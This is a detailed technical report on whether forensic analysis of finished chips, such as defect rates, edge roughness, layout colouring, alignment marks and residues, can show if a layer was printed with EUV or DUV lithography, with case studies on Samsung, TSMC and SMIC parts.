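Corrections to the mask can change the failure rate just as much. *Siemens-imec collaboration reduces stochastic failures in EUV lithography by orders of magnitude* (Latypov, Siemens) describes tests in which imec adjusted the shapes on the mask to allow for randomness. Failures fell by a factor of ten to a hundred, while the lines moved slightly from their ideal positions. Siemens sells the correction software, but imec measured the results on wafers.

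Chen's model suggests that the rate of line breaks in a metal-oxide resist at 40 nm pitch can exceed one in a trillion, or about one per square centimetre. In 2025, imec electrically tested finer metal lines, made at 20 nm pitch with one High NA EUV exposure. It used two kinds of test structure: a long winding wire that a single break would interrupt, and interlocking combs that a bridge would connect. More than 90% of the structures worked.

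DUV also produces random failures. Semiconductor Digest's *New Stochastics Solutions from Fractilia Enables Semiconductor EUV Fabs to Control Yield* describes them as already a problem in advanced DUV work, especially with double and quadruple patterning. Particles and faulty etching can also block a hole or join two wires. A missing hole in a finished chip therefore doesn't show that the chip was made with EUV. An analyst would need to show that such failures are too common, or of the wrong kind, for a DUV process.

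Chips on sale must have far lower failure rates than the research patterns. If every hole in a layer has to work, the chance of a good layer is e^(−N × p), where N is the number of holes and p is the failure rate. With a billion holes per layer, essentially no layers would be good at one failure per million, 37% would be good at one per billion, and 90% at one per ten billion. Manufacturers can lower the failure rate with larger holes, wider spacing or higher doses, or add a second hole beside the first as a backup. They may also avoid the finest pitches. Fractilia, which sells software for measuring such failures, puts the practical limit for EUV in volume production at a pitch of about 32 to 36 nm, according to a SemiWiki article on the company's white paper. That is more cautious than other industry estimates of 26 to 28 nm.

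### How many holes would a laboratory have to image?

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the laboratory images n holes. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−n × p). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure must fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

At one failure per billion holes, the laboratory must image about three billion holes. The next table converts this into area and time for a dense array at 40 nm pitch, using 4 nm pixels and a speed of one million pixels per second. *Image resolution enhancement for advanced semiconductor nodes* (2026) gives that speed as the maximum for a fast type of probe microscope, which scans the surface with a fine tip.

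| Failure rate | Holes to image | Area | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per million | 3 million | 0.005 mm² | 5 minutes |
| One per billion | 3 billion | 4.8 mm² | 3.5 days |
| One per trillion | 3 trillion | 4,800 mm² | 9.5 years |

Searching for failures that occur once per billion holes is feasible in principle. Real logic layers have far fewer holes per square millimetre, so the area and time would be several times greater. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate. To estimate it to within about 30%, the laboratory would need to find around ten failures, which means imaging ten billion holes.

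False alarms are a more serious obstacle. Puschner and colleagues got 360 in just under a square millimetre of their 28 nm chip. At that density, a search of 4.8 mm² would produce about 1,800 false alarms alongside about three real missing holes. Without the chip's design files, an analyst can recognise a missing hole only where the layout repeats, as in blocks of memory.

Testing removes many of the defects that a laboratory would look for. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer checks its circuits electrically and discards or repairs those that fail, so a missing hole that cuts a vital connection will rarely reach a customer. Defects can survive where they do little harm, such as in dummy features that carry no signal, beside a duplicate hole, or in a row of memory that the manufacturer has replaced with a spare. The failure rate in a shipped chip is thus lower than the factory's own rate,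 by an amount that outsiders don't know. One would expect a search to find nothing whether the chip was made with EUV or DUV.

A factory's scrapped wafers would be much better evidence because they keep their defects. So would test structures like imec's, but a laboratory studying a chip from a phone normally has neither.

### Which reference samples would help?

Roughness could be more useful for detecting a change in lithography than for classifying a single chip. If a factory switched one layer from DUV to EUV but kept the same pitch, a laboratory could compare that layer's edges, roughness spectrum and width variation in chips from before and after the switch. It would need several chips from each period, because wafers vary, and the same layer-removal recipe, microscope settings and noise correction for all of them. A new resist or etch could also cause a clear difference, so the strongest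 evidence of a switch would be a change in the edge correlation that also fits a change in the number of patterning steps.

The ideal reference is the same layer, made in the same factory from the same materials, once with EUV and once with DUV. Samsung's memory chips made with and without EUV come close. SMIC has older chips that analysts believe it made with DUV, but no confirmed EUV chip to compare them with. EUV chips from TSMC or Samsung are a poor substitute because their resists, etches and metals differ from SMIC's in ways that could easily outweigh the effect of the light.

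Comparing how much widths vary is less demanding, because parts of the same chip can serve as controls. Wires well above 76 nm pitch almost certainly come from a single exposure, so they and the insulation between them should vary in width by about the same amount. Fins at around 30 nm pitch very probably come from spacers, even on a chip with EUV layers, so their widths should vary much less than those of some of the gaps between them. If the laboratory's measurements can't reproduce both results, they aren't good enough to classify the disputed layer.

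## What can the layout, and traces of the machine itself, reveal?

Roughness and random defects come from chance, but a designer decides where each wire runs, turns and ends. Each printing method makes some of these layouts cheap to manufacture and others expensive, so a layout hints at the method. The hint is often weak, because designers may keep a layout that suits DUV even when the factory has EUV.

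### Straight lines and bends

With spacer patterning, each wire follows one track of a fixed grid and ends at a cut. To change direction, the signal has to pass through a via to another layer. Pieces of line that the circuit doesn't need may stay in the chip as unconnected dummy wires. A single EUV exposure, by contrast, can print wires that turn corners, wide wires beside narrow ones, and holes that follow no grid.

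Snyder and colleagues list scattered vias, metal routing, and shapes that extend in two directions as uses for EUV in logic chips. They also cite Intel images in which EUV corners came out sharp and stayed sharp through etching. The optics that limit pitch also round corners, so EUV can print a corner about three and a half times tighter than DUV.

Bends at a fine pitch are probably the most useful sign in a layout. In *Application of EUV resolution enhancement techniques (RET)* (2016), Kim, Wood and colleagues used standard EUV optics and a single exposure for logic and memory cells with wires in both directions, at pitches of 36 and 32 nm. At 28 nm pitch, according to SemiWiki, standard EUV can't print horizontal and vertical lines in the same exposure. Lines that fine require lighting the mask from two opposite sides, and horizontal and vertical lines need different pairs of sides.

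DUV can also make bends. SemiWiki describes meandering wires in memory chips, where three wires in one stretch take up the same width as four in another. The designer can't simply assign alternate wires to two masks there, so one wire is split between the masks and the factory joins the pieces where they overlap. A badly aligned join might leave a notch or bulge in the finished wire, which would be direct evidence of two exposures.

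A dense layer with bends in both directions at 32 to 36 nm pitch would thus be fairly good evidence of EUV. The main reason for caution is that Chen has proposed a way to make such corners with SAQP and three or four DUV masks, though no factory is known to have used it.

Straight lines are much weaker evidence of DUV. In *Impact of EUV patterning scenario on different design styles*, Chiou, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared ways to print wires near 30 nm pitch, where they expected DUV to need more than four exposures. A single EUV exposure printed bends especially well, but the widths and ends of straight lines were hard to keep uniform. Spacers controlled the widths better. The cuts usually have a looser pitch than the wires, so one EUV exposure could print them. A factory with EUV therefore has a good technical reason to choose a layout that looks like DUV work.

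The ratio of M1 wires to gates is no better as a test. Ahmad and Wagner found three M1 wires for every two gates on SMIC's N+3, but one per gate on TSMC's N6. They see SMIC's ratio as a way to recover density and routing freedom without EUV. But they list the same three-to-two ratio for N7+ and the N5 family, which use EUV, and for Intel's 10 nm process, which made its wires without EUV.

### How close can two line ends be?

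A narrow gap between the facing ends of two wires does not necessarily indicate EUV. DUV would leave a wide gap if it printed the ends directly, but a cut can make the gap narrow with either kind of light. SemiWiki describes cuts about 15 nm wide, or half the pitch, for a logic cell with wires at about 30 nm pitch.

An opening that size could easily damage the next wire. The factory therefore makes neighbouring lines from two materials, such as silicon nitride and a carbon film, so it can etch one without harming the other. This takes at least three masks, one for the lines and one for each material's cuts. The article argues that EUV would need the same three masks, because reliable cutting requires two materials whichever light prints the lines.

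Line ends are a problem for EUV too, because their positions vary at random. In *EUV Tip-to-Tip Variation Mitigation for Beyond 7nm BEOL Layers*, Chen, Sun and colleagues simulated four arrangements of line ends and adjusted the illumination to sharpen them. With the strongest adjustment, their measure of sharpness rose from 71.4 to 85.8 for one arrangement but fell from 81.8 to 79.1 for another. One exposure could not sharpen every gap at once, so the design rules have to allow for the worst gap.

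For DUV, chentfred recommends a gap of at least 24 nm between line ends at a wire pitch of 24 nm. A cut can make a 12 nm gap, but the wider one saves masks. These are design figures, not measurements from chips on sale, but they make it hard to tell whether DUV or EUV made a gap of 15 or 24 nm.

The shape of a trench's ends might be more informative, because it could distinguish direct printing from cutting. A trench printed directly should end in a rounded tip that curves outward. If a round block stopped the trench, the end should curve inward around the block. However, etching blurs both shapes, and the idea is untested. It also would not show which light printed the block.

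### Counting exposures by colouring the holes

Holes and cuts allow a more exact test, because factories often print them directly. It has three steps:

1. Mark the centre of every hole in the layer.
2. Join any two holes that are too close for one DUV exposure to print both.
3. Colour the holes so that no two joined holes have the same colour, using as few colours as possible.

Each colour represents one mask, so the least number of colours is the least number of DUV exposures.

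If the DUV limit is 76 nm and three holes are each 50 nm from the other two, all three pairs are joined because no two holes can share a DUV exposure. Each hole therefore needs its own colour, and the layer needs three exposures. Standard EUV could print all three holes at once, since imec has used it for holes at 40 nm pitch. The table applies both limits to this cluster and three others.

| Cluster | Distances between holes | Least DUV exposures | Least EUV exposures |
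|---|---|---|---|
| Three holes in a triangle | 50 nm | 3 | 1 |
| Five holes in a ring | 50 and 81 nm | 3 | 1 |
| Four holes in a square | 50 and 71 nm | 4 | 1 |
| The same square with a fifth hole in the middle | 35, 50 and 71 nm | 5 | 2 |

The ring needs three colours even though no three of its holes are all close to one another. If two colours alternate around it, the fifth hole ends up next to one of the same colour.

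The result for the square depends on the limit the analyst chooses. Its diagonals are about 71 nm, right at the physical limit for DUV lines. If diagonal neighbours could share a mask, two exposures would be enough. Holes are harder to print than lines, so the real limit is probably higher than 76 nm, and chentfred uses about 100 nm. A low limit is the cautious choice because it forces fewer pairs of holes onto separate masks, so it can only reduce the exposure count. The triangle is the safest example because it needs three exposures at any limit above 50 nm.

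Chip designers solve the same problem, called layout decomposition, when they divide a layer between masks. *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond* (Yu and Pan, 2014) presents software that does this for four or more masks. The software links shapes based on the distance between their edges instead of their centres, but the principle is the same. Yu and Pan found that contact holes inside ordinary logic cells can form groups of four that three masks can't separate. Dense layouts also contained many groups of five shapes that were all too close to one another to share a mask, like the last cluster in the table.

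Two masks are enough unless the joined shapes form a closed loop with an odd number of members, which is easy to check. Checking whether three masks are enough is much harder. According to *Layout decomposition for triple patterning lithography* (2014), this problem is NP-complete even when none of the joining lines cross, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Researchers therefore keep developing approximate methods, such as the one in *Scalable Multiple Patterning Layout Decomposition Implemented by a Distribution Evolutionary Algorithm* (2023).

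A teardown analyst can avoid most of this difficulty, because finding one small cluster that needs four colours is enough to show that a layer needs at least four DUV exposures. When there are four masks, Yu and Pan's software sets aside any shape joined to fewer than four others, because a colour will always be left for it. Repeating this step leaves only the difficult clusters to examine.

### When the count is wrong

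The number of colours is a true minimum only if every hole needs its own separate image on a mask. In *A Subtle Design Rule Implementation Can Significantly Reduce Multipatterning*, chentfred gives a counterexample using self-aligned vias, which form only where a wire in the upper layer crosses one in the lower layer. The exposure selects which crossings get holes, and the wires determine the edges of those holes.

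One large opening in a mask can therefore make two holes at diagonally neighbouring crossings, as long as it doesn't uncover a crossing where no hole should be. If a wire ends nearby and the gap after it is wide enough, the unwanted crossing disappears. In chentfred's example, this cuts the number of exposures needed for three closely spaced holes from three to two. He argues that two DUV exposures could handle realistic via layouts for a 3 nm-class process with wires at 24 nm pitch. In 2021, TSMC described its own work on fully self-aligned vias.

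Before using the test, an analyst should therefore check in cross-section whether the edges of the vias line up with the wires above and below. If they do, the number of colours can overstate the number of exposures.

Other methods also reduce the number of exposures. *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes* proposes using spacers to form a diagonal grid of possible hole positions, then further masks to select the ones the circuit needs. It estimates that a layer of self-aligned vias would take three DUV exposures or two EUV exposures. At that ratio, the cost difference would be weak evidence of which light a factory used.

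The line ends on a finished chip also don't show how many openings made them, because one wide opening can cut two neighbouring wires. For one layout with wires at 24 nm pitch, chentfred finds that three DUV cut masks are enough if the gaps are wide enough to merge some cuts. With gaps of only half a pitch, the layout would need more than four.

Even a correct count only establishes how many exposures DUV would need. Slides by Snyder and colleagues describe Samsung using three interleaved exposures for wires at 48 nm pitch in its 10 nm process, so a count of three is ordinary for DUV. They also describe TSMC replacing four DUV masks with one EUV mask at several points in its processes. A count of four or five would therefore suggest EUV in a TSMC chip but, as with pitch, would be much weaker evidence of it in an SMIC chip.

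The colouring could also support a more direct test. If a factory printed the holes with three DUV masks, each mask would have its own small placement error, which would shift all its holes together. The colouring predicts which holes share a mask. For a shift of 1 nm and a random error of 1 nm per hole, the earlier calculation for gaps gives a minimum of about 18 holes per group. Most layouts allow more than one colouring, so the analyst would have to choose the grouping before measuring. A clear shared shift would be evidence of several exposures, but finding none could simply mean that the factory aligned its masks well. No published teardown appears to have tried this.

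### One layout, printed both ways

TSMC's N7, made with DUV alone, and N6, made with EUV on some layers, have the same pitches. When TSMC (2019) announced N6, it said that the design rules were fully compatible with those of N7. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2020 that the switch to EUV on some layers improves yield and shortens production. According to TSMC's description of the processes, customers could either draw a new layout with smaller cells or move an existing N7 design to N6 at the same die size and with fewer masks.

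A chip moved in the second way would keep the straight lines, cuts and hole positions that its designers chose for DUV. An analyst who inferred the lithography from the layout would wrongly call it a DUV chip. The reuse also made commercial sense, since customers had already paid to design and test the N7 version.

### Alignment marks at the edge of the die

Before exposing a wafer, a lithography machine locates it by reading marks that an earlier step left in the silicon or the layers above. The design of the marks depends partly on the machine that reads them. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation*, a guide to an older ASML machine, describes narrow marks that fit in the dicing streets, the strips between dies where the factory later cuts the wafer. MIT's *Guide to making Nikon i-stepper alignment marks* covers the different designs that Nikon machines require. Factories also put test pads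 in the streets, with stacked structures for each layer, as Chip Scale Review (2020) describes.

Dicing destroys much of this material. If the saw removed 30 µm from the middle of an 80 µm street, a 40 µm mark centred there would keep only 5 µm on each side. More of the mark would survive if it were nearer the edge of the street, and all of it would survive if it were inside the die's protective border.

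Even a complete alignment mark might not show whether EUV or DUV printed the layer. ASML makes both kinds of machine, and a factory often exposes one layer with EUV and the next with DUV, so the DUV machine has to line up with a layer that the EUV machine printed. A mark's design is therefore better evidence of which machine read it than of which machine printed it. A mark that matches no known ASML or Nikon design could point to an unfamiliar machine, perhaps one built in China, but that machine could still use DUV.

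Counting the alignment marks might be more useful than identifying them. Factories check the placement of separate exposures, so a layer made with three masks may have more marks than a layer made with one. The surviving marks could then help show how many exposures the layer took. This is also untested, and a factory could reuse mark positions or erase marks in later steps. No published work appears to have identified a lithography machine from marks on a finished chip.

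### The machine's distortion pattern

No lens or set of mirrors places every part of an image perfectly. The small errors form a pattern across the exposed area, and engineers call this pattern the machine's fingerprint. They detect it by comparing the positions of features in two layers.

Raaijmakers (2021) describes how ASML measures alignment errors between layers. In one test, a machine prints 49 marks across the exposed area, then prints a second layer and measures how far each mark has moved. In ASML's best results, the largest errors were 0.7 to 0.8 nm when the same new DUV machine printed both layers, and 1.2 nm when a DUV machine printed one layer and an EUV machine printed the other. This difference is too small to classify an unknown chip, especially since an earlier generation of DUV machines had an error of 3 nm in 2010.

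The shape of the error pattern could be more distinctive than its size. ASML found an error that had the same shape in every area scanned in one direction and was flipped in areas scanned in the other. The cause was the pellicle, a thin film that protects a DUV mask from dust. Air pressure bends the film as the mask accelerates, and the bent film displaces the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. An EUV mask moves in a near-vacuum, so air should not cause the same error.

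ASML now predicts the bending and corrects for it, leaving an error of only 0.1 to 0.2 nm. Other corrections blur the fingerprint further. ASML says its machines can adjust chip by chip, and Nikon sells software that corrects the distortion of each exposed area so that layers match those from other types of machine.

A finished chip also contains too little of the pattern that a machine exposes at once. Current DUV and standard EUV machines can expose up to 26 × 33 mm at a time. By area, that is enough for about six dies the size of the Kirin 9030, and a buyer doesn't know which position a given die came from. *IC Wafer for Identification of Circuit Dies After Dicing* (Liu, 2019) proposes solving this by adding a reference feature to each die, but the factory would have to include it.

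The laboratory would then have to measure the displacement between two layers at many places on each die. If each feature's measurement had a random error of 1 nm, the laboratory would need to average 400 features at each place to reduce the error to 0.05 nm, about the precision needed to detect a remaining pellicle error of 0.1 to 0.2 nm. Distortion in the microscope would have to be even smaller. Factories routinely measure these displacement patterns, but no one appears to have recovered such a pattern from a finished chip and used it to identify the machine.

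### Shadows from the EUV mask

An EUV mask is a mirror covered with a pattern of absorbing material. Light has to hit it at an angle so that the reflected beam can leave by a different path. In current machines that angle is 6° and the absorber is 60 to 80 nm thick, according to *Characterization and mitigation of 3D mask effects in extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Erdmann, Xu and colleagues, 2017). The absorber therefore casts a shadow, which at the centre of the exposed strip shifts horizontal lines and changes their width but hardly affects vertical ones.

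In *The impact on OPC and SRAF caused by EUV shadowing effect*, Jiang estimates the displacement as the thickness multiplied by the tangent of 6°. For a 70 nm absorber, this is 7.4 nm on the mask. The machine reduces the image fourfold, so the displacement on the wafer is about 1.8 nm.

The direction of the light also changes along the curved strip that the machine illuminates, from 66° at one end to 90° in the middle and 114° at the other. Multiplying the shift by the sine of this angle gives the value for horizontal lines, and multiplying it by the cosine gives the value for vertical lines.

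| Position along the strip | Shift of horizontal lines | Shift of vertical lines |
|---|---|---|
| One end (66°) | 1.7 nm | 0.75 nm |
| Middle (90°) | 1.8 nm | 0 |
| Other end (114°) | 1.7 nm | 0.75 nm the other way |

The shift of the vertical lines may not be a useful EUV signature, even though it reverses across the strip. It grows in proportion to the distance from the middle, exactly as a slight magnification error would, and lithography machines already correct for magnification. The constant part of the horizontal shift is also easy to remove. Erdmann and colleagues say that engineers can compensate for it by moving the mask slightly or adjusting its pattern.

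Differences in width are harder to correct fully. Jiang compared simulations with wafer measurements at seven positions along the strip. A simulation that ignored the changing angle matched the wafers well in the middle but less well towards the ends. A table of corrections for each position reduced the average error, but individual patterns still had errors because the shadow's effect depends on the shape. A full simulation at each position predicted the widths better, and a mask maker can use these predictions to correct the pattern.

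Any remaining trace would be a small difference in width that depends on a feature's shape and its position in the exposed area. Etching also causes variations across the wafer, and most fine wiring layers have lines in only one direction, so an analyst can't compare horizontal lines with vertical ones. Erdmann and colleagues note that DUV masks can cause similar three-dimensional effects, though without the 6° tilt. The best test would be to compare the same holes on many dies from different positions, but no one has published a demonstration of this on a finished chip.

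### Chemical residue

Tin is the obvious element to look for, because ASML's EUV machines make light by firing a laser at tin droplets, and some resists developed for EUV contain tin oxide. Factories monitor wafers for metal contamination because small amounts can damage transistors or spread to other machines.

Very little of this tin should reach the finished chip. The resist lies on temporary films, and the factory removes both before it completes the layer. Even if ten billion tin atoms per square centimetre remained, a TEM slice 562.5 nm wide and 100 nm thick would contain about six, far too few for the X-ray spectroscopy that teardown laboratories use to identify materials. Methods that sample a larger area can detect lower concentrations, but they also pick up tin from other sources, including the solder that connects the chip to its package.

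A thin layer of tin confined to one wiring level would be more informative than tin in general because it might come from a tin-based resist, although the factory could have used tin for another purpose. A lack of tin would be almost no evidence against EUV, since many EUV processes use resists without metal. No published study appears to have shown that residue on a finished chip can distinguish EUV from DUV.

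### Electrical fingerprints

Researchers have used electrical measurements to identify which factory made a chip, rather than which light the factory used. Helinski, Cole and colleagues, in *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, designed a test chip with resistors, capacitors and small oscillating circuits. Two factories made 159 working copies. A machine-learning program trained on chips of known origin identified the factory with up to 98.7% accuracy. Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, used electrical measurements to distinguish chips made in an approved factory from those of unknown origin.

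Such a method could in principle look for a change from DUV to EUV, but the results of Helinski and colleagues suggest two problems. First, the program distinguished two batches from the same factory with up to 98.8% accuracy, so an ordinary change between batches could look as significant as a new machine. Second, the most informative measurement wasn't the one most directly tied to printing. Classifying chips by the best single measurement, taken from a type of capacitor, gave the wrong factory about 4% of the time. Using the resistance of the lowest metal wires, which should depend more directly on how the factory printed them, gave the wrong factory 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. These were 350 nm chips with much wider wires than a modern processor, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with EUV and DUV versions of the same layer.

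## How well do these signs work on chips whose lithography is known?

The obvious test is to look for these signs in chips whose makers have said which layers they printed with EUV. Few manufacturers give that much detail. The published comparisons are small, and the best one covers memory chips.

### One Samsung memory generation, made both ways

In DRAM, the main memory of phones and computers, each cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called a bit line, and circuits called sense amplifiers read the charge. In early 2020 Samsung announced two versions of its D1z generation of DRAM, one made with DUV alone and the other partly with EUV. Both appeared in Galaxy S21 phones a year later, and Choe (2021) compared them for TechInsights in *Samsung D1z LPDDR5 DRAM with EUV Lithography (EUVL)*.

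| | 16 Gb die | 12 Gb die |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Galaxy S21 and S21+ | Galaxy S21 Ultra |
| Die marking | K4L6E165YB | K4L2E165YC |
| EUV masks | None | One |
| Cell size | 0.00197 µm² | 0.00197 µm² |
| Design rule (nominal feature size) | 15.7 nm | 15.7 nm |
| Die area | 61.20 mm² | 43.98 mm² |
| Storage per mm² | 0.261 Gb | 0.273 Gb |

The one EUV mask makes small metal pads in both the cell array and the sense amplifiers. Those in the cell array are storage node landing pads, which connect the transistors to the capacitors, and those in the sense amplifiers are bit line pads. Choe gives the layer's critical dimension or pitch as about 40 nm and the line width in the bit line pads as 13.5 nm. That width matches EUV's wavelength only by coincidence. If 40 nm is the pitch, the layer needs at least two patterning steps with DUV but only one exposure with EUV.

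The two versions have the same cell size and design rule, so these dimensions don't distinguish them. The EUV die stores 4.6% more per square millimetre, but Choe also lists two dies from the previous generation, D1y, that differ by 9% although neither used EUV. Storage per square millimetre depends on how much of the die the designers give to circuits other than memory cells.

TechInsights' *Samsung 12Gb D1z LPDDR5 with EUV Lithography Applied* (2021) credits the EUV process with 15% higher productivity than D1y. The 16 Gb die was made without EUV and has the same smaller cells, so at least the reduction in cell size did not depend on EUV.

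The two dies visibly differed at the edges of their bit line pads. Choe showed images of the pads from both dies and concluded that EUV had reduced their edge roughness and "might" reduce bridges and short circuits. This agrees with Raley and colleagues' measurements at 40 nm pitch, where a single EUV exposure gave smoother edges than DUV with SADP.

Choe published no roughness figure and did not say how many pads or dies the team examined. The Korean trade outlet The Elec nevertheless reported that roughness had "decreased significantly".

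Measuring the difference would take little material. The error in an LER estimate from n independent points is about 1/√(2n) of its value, so the difference between two equally rough dies has an error of about 1/√n of that value. For an 84% chance of detecting a 20% difference, an analyst needs an error of about 6.7%, or 225 points per die. If points 20 nm apart are independent, that is 4.5 µm of edge, which a few dozen pads could supply. The analyst would also need several dies of each version, which would be harder to collect, to distinguish a difference between EUV and DUV from ordinary variation between wafers.

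It was not a blind comparison either. Choe knew that Samsung had developed both versions, and the article opens with relief at having found the EUV one "after months of waiting". It doesn't explain how TechInsights decided which die was made with EUV. If the analysts worked it out from the pads, they did identify the lithography from the chip, although a guess between two dies would be right half the time. But they may have already known from another source, in which case the images only illustrate the answer.

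The dies also differ in design, not just lithography. Choe thinks Samsung began with both versions and then moved all D1z production of this type to EUV, so the EUV die may be the later one, with a better resist or etch. Still, this is the best public evidence that a change of lithography can leave a visible trace in a finished chip, at least when a DUV version of the same layer is available for comparison.

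### Memory makers that use EUV to different degrees

Two generations later, the three largest DRAM makers were using EUV to very different degrees. Micron used none. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* describes Micron's next generation as its first in production with EUV. SK hynix reportedly used four EUV layers (Chen, *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*). Choe had predicted in 2021 that Samsung would use more EUV steps than the single one in D1z.

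Choe (2025) gives measurements for all three in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*. The active areas are the strips of silicon that contain the transistors, and the word lines are the wires that switch them.

| | Samsung D1b | SK hynix D1b | Micron D1β |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV layers | More than one expected | Four reported | None |
| Active-area pitch | 23.5 nm | 23.4 nm | 24.0 nm |
| Word-line pitch | 32.6 nm | 33.1 nm | 34.0 nm |
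| Bit-line pitch | 37.6 nm | 37.9 nm | 39.0 nm |
| Cell size | 0.00123 µm² | 0.00125 µm² | 0.00133 µm² |
| Storage per mm² | 447 Mb | 431 Mb | 435 Mb |
| Shape of landing pads | Round | Round | Round |

Micron's cell is 8% larger than Samsung's, but this is weak evidence that EUV made the cells smaller. One of the three companies had to have the largest cell, and the order could easily come from their design choices. Over the whole die, Micron stored slightly more per square millimetre than SK hynix. The landing pads were the first feature Samsung printed with EUV in D1z, yet their shape is the same on all three chips.

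Micron's chip is also better evidence of what DUV can do in volume production. Its active areas have a pitch of 24.0 nm, finer than the 27 nm pitch of the fins that Samsung made with DUV. A 24 nm pitch somewhere on a chip therefore doesn't prove that EUV was used. But a memory array is much more regular than a logic circuit, so Micron's chip doesn't show that a factory could make a processor's wires at that pitch with DUV.

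The contrast was still large in the next generation. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Micron had used EUV on only one layer of its D1γ samples, while SK hynix was reported to be aiming for five. TechInsights has examined chips from both companies. Its *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) mentions "clear differences", especially in the measured figures, but those figures are available only on TechInsights' platform.

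Even large differences would be hard to attribute to EUV, because the two companies also use different cell designs and materials. Comparing Micron's D1β, which has no EUV layers, with its D1γ, which has one, would remove the difference between companies. But dimensions also change between generations, so this comparison would isolate the effect of EUV less well than comparing Samsung's two D1z dies. The layer counts come from press reports and company statements, not published measurements.

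Memory can also confuse a search for undeclared EUV. Ahmad and Wagner identified the memory dies above one Kirin 9030 as Samsung's K4L2E165YD, from the generation after D1z. Samsung had planned to use more EUV for this generation. A Huawei phone can therefore contain silicon made with EUV even if SMIC has no EUV machine, so an analyst has to be sure which die a sample came from.

### Two Kirin 990s, and an announcement that didn't fit

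Huawei sold its Kirin 990 phone processor in two versions in 2019. TSMC made the ordinary version on N7, using only DUV, and the 5G version on N7+, which TSMC describes as its first EUV process in volume production. The two chips have the same designer and foundry and came out within a few months of each other, so they seem ideal for testing these signs.

No published teardown seems to have used these signs on chips whose lithography is known. In *Introducing the Kirin 990 5G*, Yang and Wegner (2019) assigned the chip's two versions to N7 and N7+ six days after the 5G phones went on sale, while TechInsights' analysis was still in progress. They measured the 5G die at 113.31 mm² but gave no evidence about its lithography. Huawei had already advertised the 5G chip as using "7nm+ EUV" in *Kirin 990 series*.

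TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 990 5G TSMC 7 nm FinFET (N7+ EUV) Process* lists plan-view images of the fins, gates, contacts and finest metal layers, with measurements of the standard cells. These would help in comparing the chip with its N7 version. But the listing uses EUV as a label for the process and doesn't include a test of whether EUV printed any of those layers.

Die area doesn't provide such a test. Yang and Wegner found that the 5G chip was 30% smaller than the older Kirin 980 processor and its separate 5G modem combined. Putting a processor and a modem on one die saves area with any lithography, because the two can share circuits.

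The layouts of the two Kirin 990s also differ for reasons other than the light used to print them because, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*, N7+ has different design rules from N7. For example, Ahmad and Wagner list N7+, but not N7, as having three M1 wires for every two gates. An analyst who studied only these two processes might mistake that ratio for a sign of EUV, but TSMC's later N3E process uses EUV and has one M1 wire per gate.

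More N7+ samples may be hard to find. AnandTech reported that TSMC was making N7+ chips for several customers, of which Huawei was the most prominent, but Ahmad and Wagner say that Huawei was the only customer.

TechInsights does not always accept a manufacturer's label. *Samsung Announces the Exynos 9825 SoC* (Frumusanu, 2019) reported that Samsung presented the Exynos 9825 as the first 7 nm EUV chip. TechInsights did not recognise Samsung's "true" 7 nm process in that chip, but did in the later Exynos 990.

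But the features TechInsights used for that identification were not clear signs of EUV. One was the 27 nm fin pitch, but Samsung made those fins with DUV, according to WikiChip Fuse. Another was the height of the logic cells, which was 270 nm with three fins per transistor, compared with 300 nm for the equivalent cells on TSMC's N7. TechInsights credited EUV with the higher density, but it also noted that Intel's 10 nm process, which used DUV for its finest wires, had cells 272 nm high, with fewer fins in some transistors. TechInsights had good evidence that the two Samsung chips came from different processes, but not of which layers of either chip, if any, Samsung had printed with EUV.

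### SemiAnalysis and the N6 chip

Ahmad and Wagner's 2026 teardown gives the most candid account of a chip from an EUV process. They used MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget-phone processor, as a reference for judging SMIC's work. TSMC makes the G99 on N6, which it says has more EUV layers than N7+.

Ahmad and Wagner put the pitch of M0, M2 and M3 at about 40 nm and judged these layers consistent with double patterning. But they would not identify any layer as made with EUV, because their cross-sections could not show the "lithography wavelength".

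The analysts knew that the process uses EUV and could have guessed at a likely layer, but they declined to name one. This suggests that their cross-sections didn't show clear enough signs of EUV. If SMIC had used EUV in the same way, on a few layers of a process whose pitches DUV could also reach, similar cross-sections would probably not have revealed it.

Even Ahmad and Wagner's judgement about double patterning is uncertain, because one EUV exposure can also print a 40 nm pitch. They report no alternating gaps or widths on N6 that would point to spacers, but their close-ups of the wiring show only about 14 gaps at this pitch, and establishing a 1 nm difference takes about 36. A wider image of the same chip spans 3.91 µm, or about 97 gaps before allowing for wide power wires, but it was used to show the whole stack of wiring and may not be sharp enough.

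The slices may also have missed the layers printed with EUV. TSMC has not said which N6 layers those are. If they are cuts or vias, most of the evidence would be visible from above, at the ends of wires and in the positions of holes. Ahmad and Wagner's result is therefore strong evidence against identifying EUV from a few cross-sections, but much weaker evidence against methods that image a large area from above.

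TechInsights assigns a type of lithography to individual layers. It could show how reliable its method is by applying it to N6 without using TSMC's announcements, then asking TSMC which layers it got right.

### Identifying the factory with statistics

Researchers have tested more systematically whether a chip can reveal which factory made it. Their experiments are useful here mainly for their design, because they used electrical measurements, which reflect every manufacturing step and not just the lithography.

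In *Techniques for foundry identification* (2014), Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak proposed comparing whole distributions instead of single values. Their method estimates the channel length (the distance current travels under the gate) and switch-on voltage of many transistors. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two samples. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the samples probably come from different sources. They also studied how the number of measurements and measurement error affect the rate of correct identifications.

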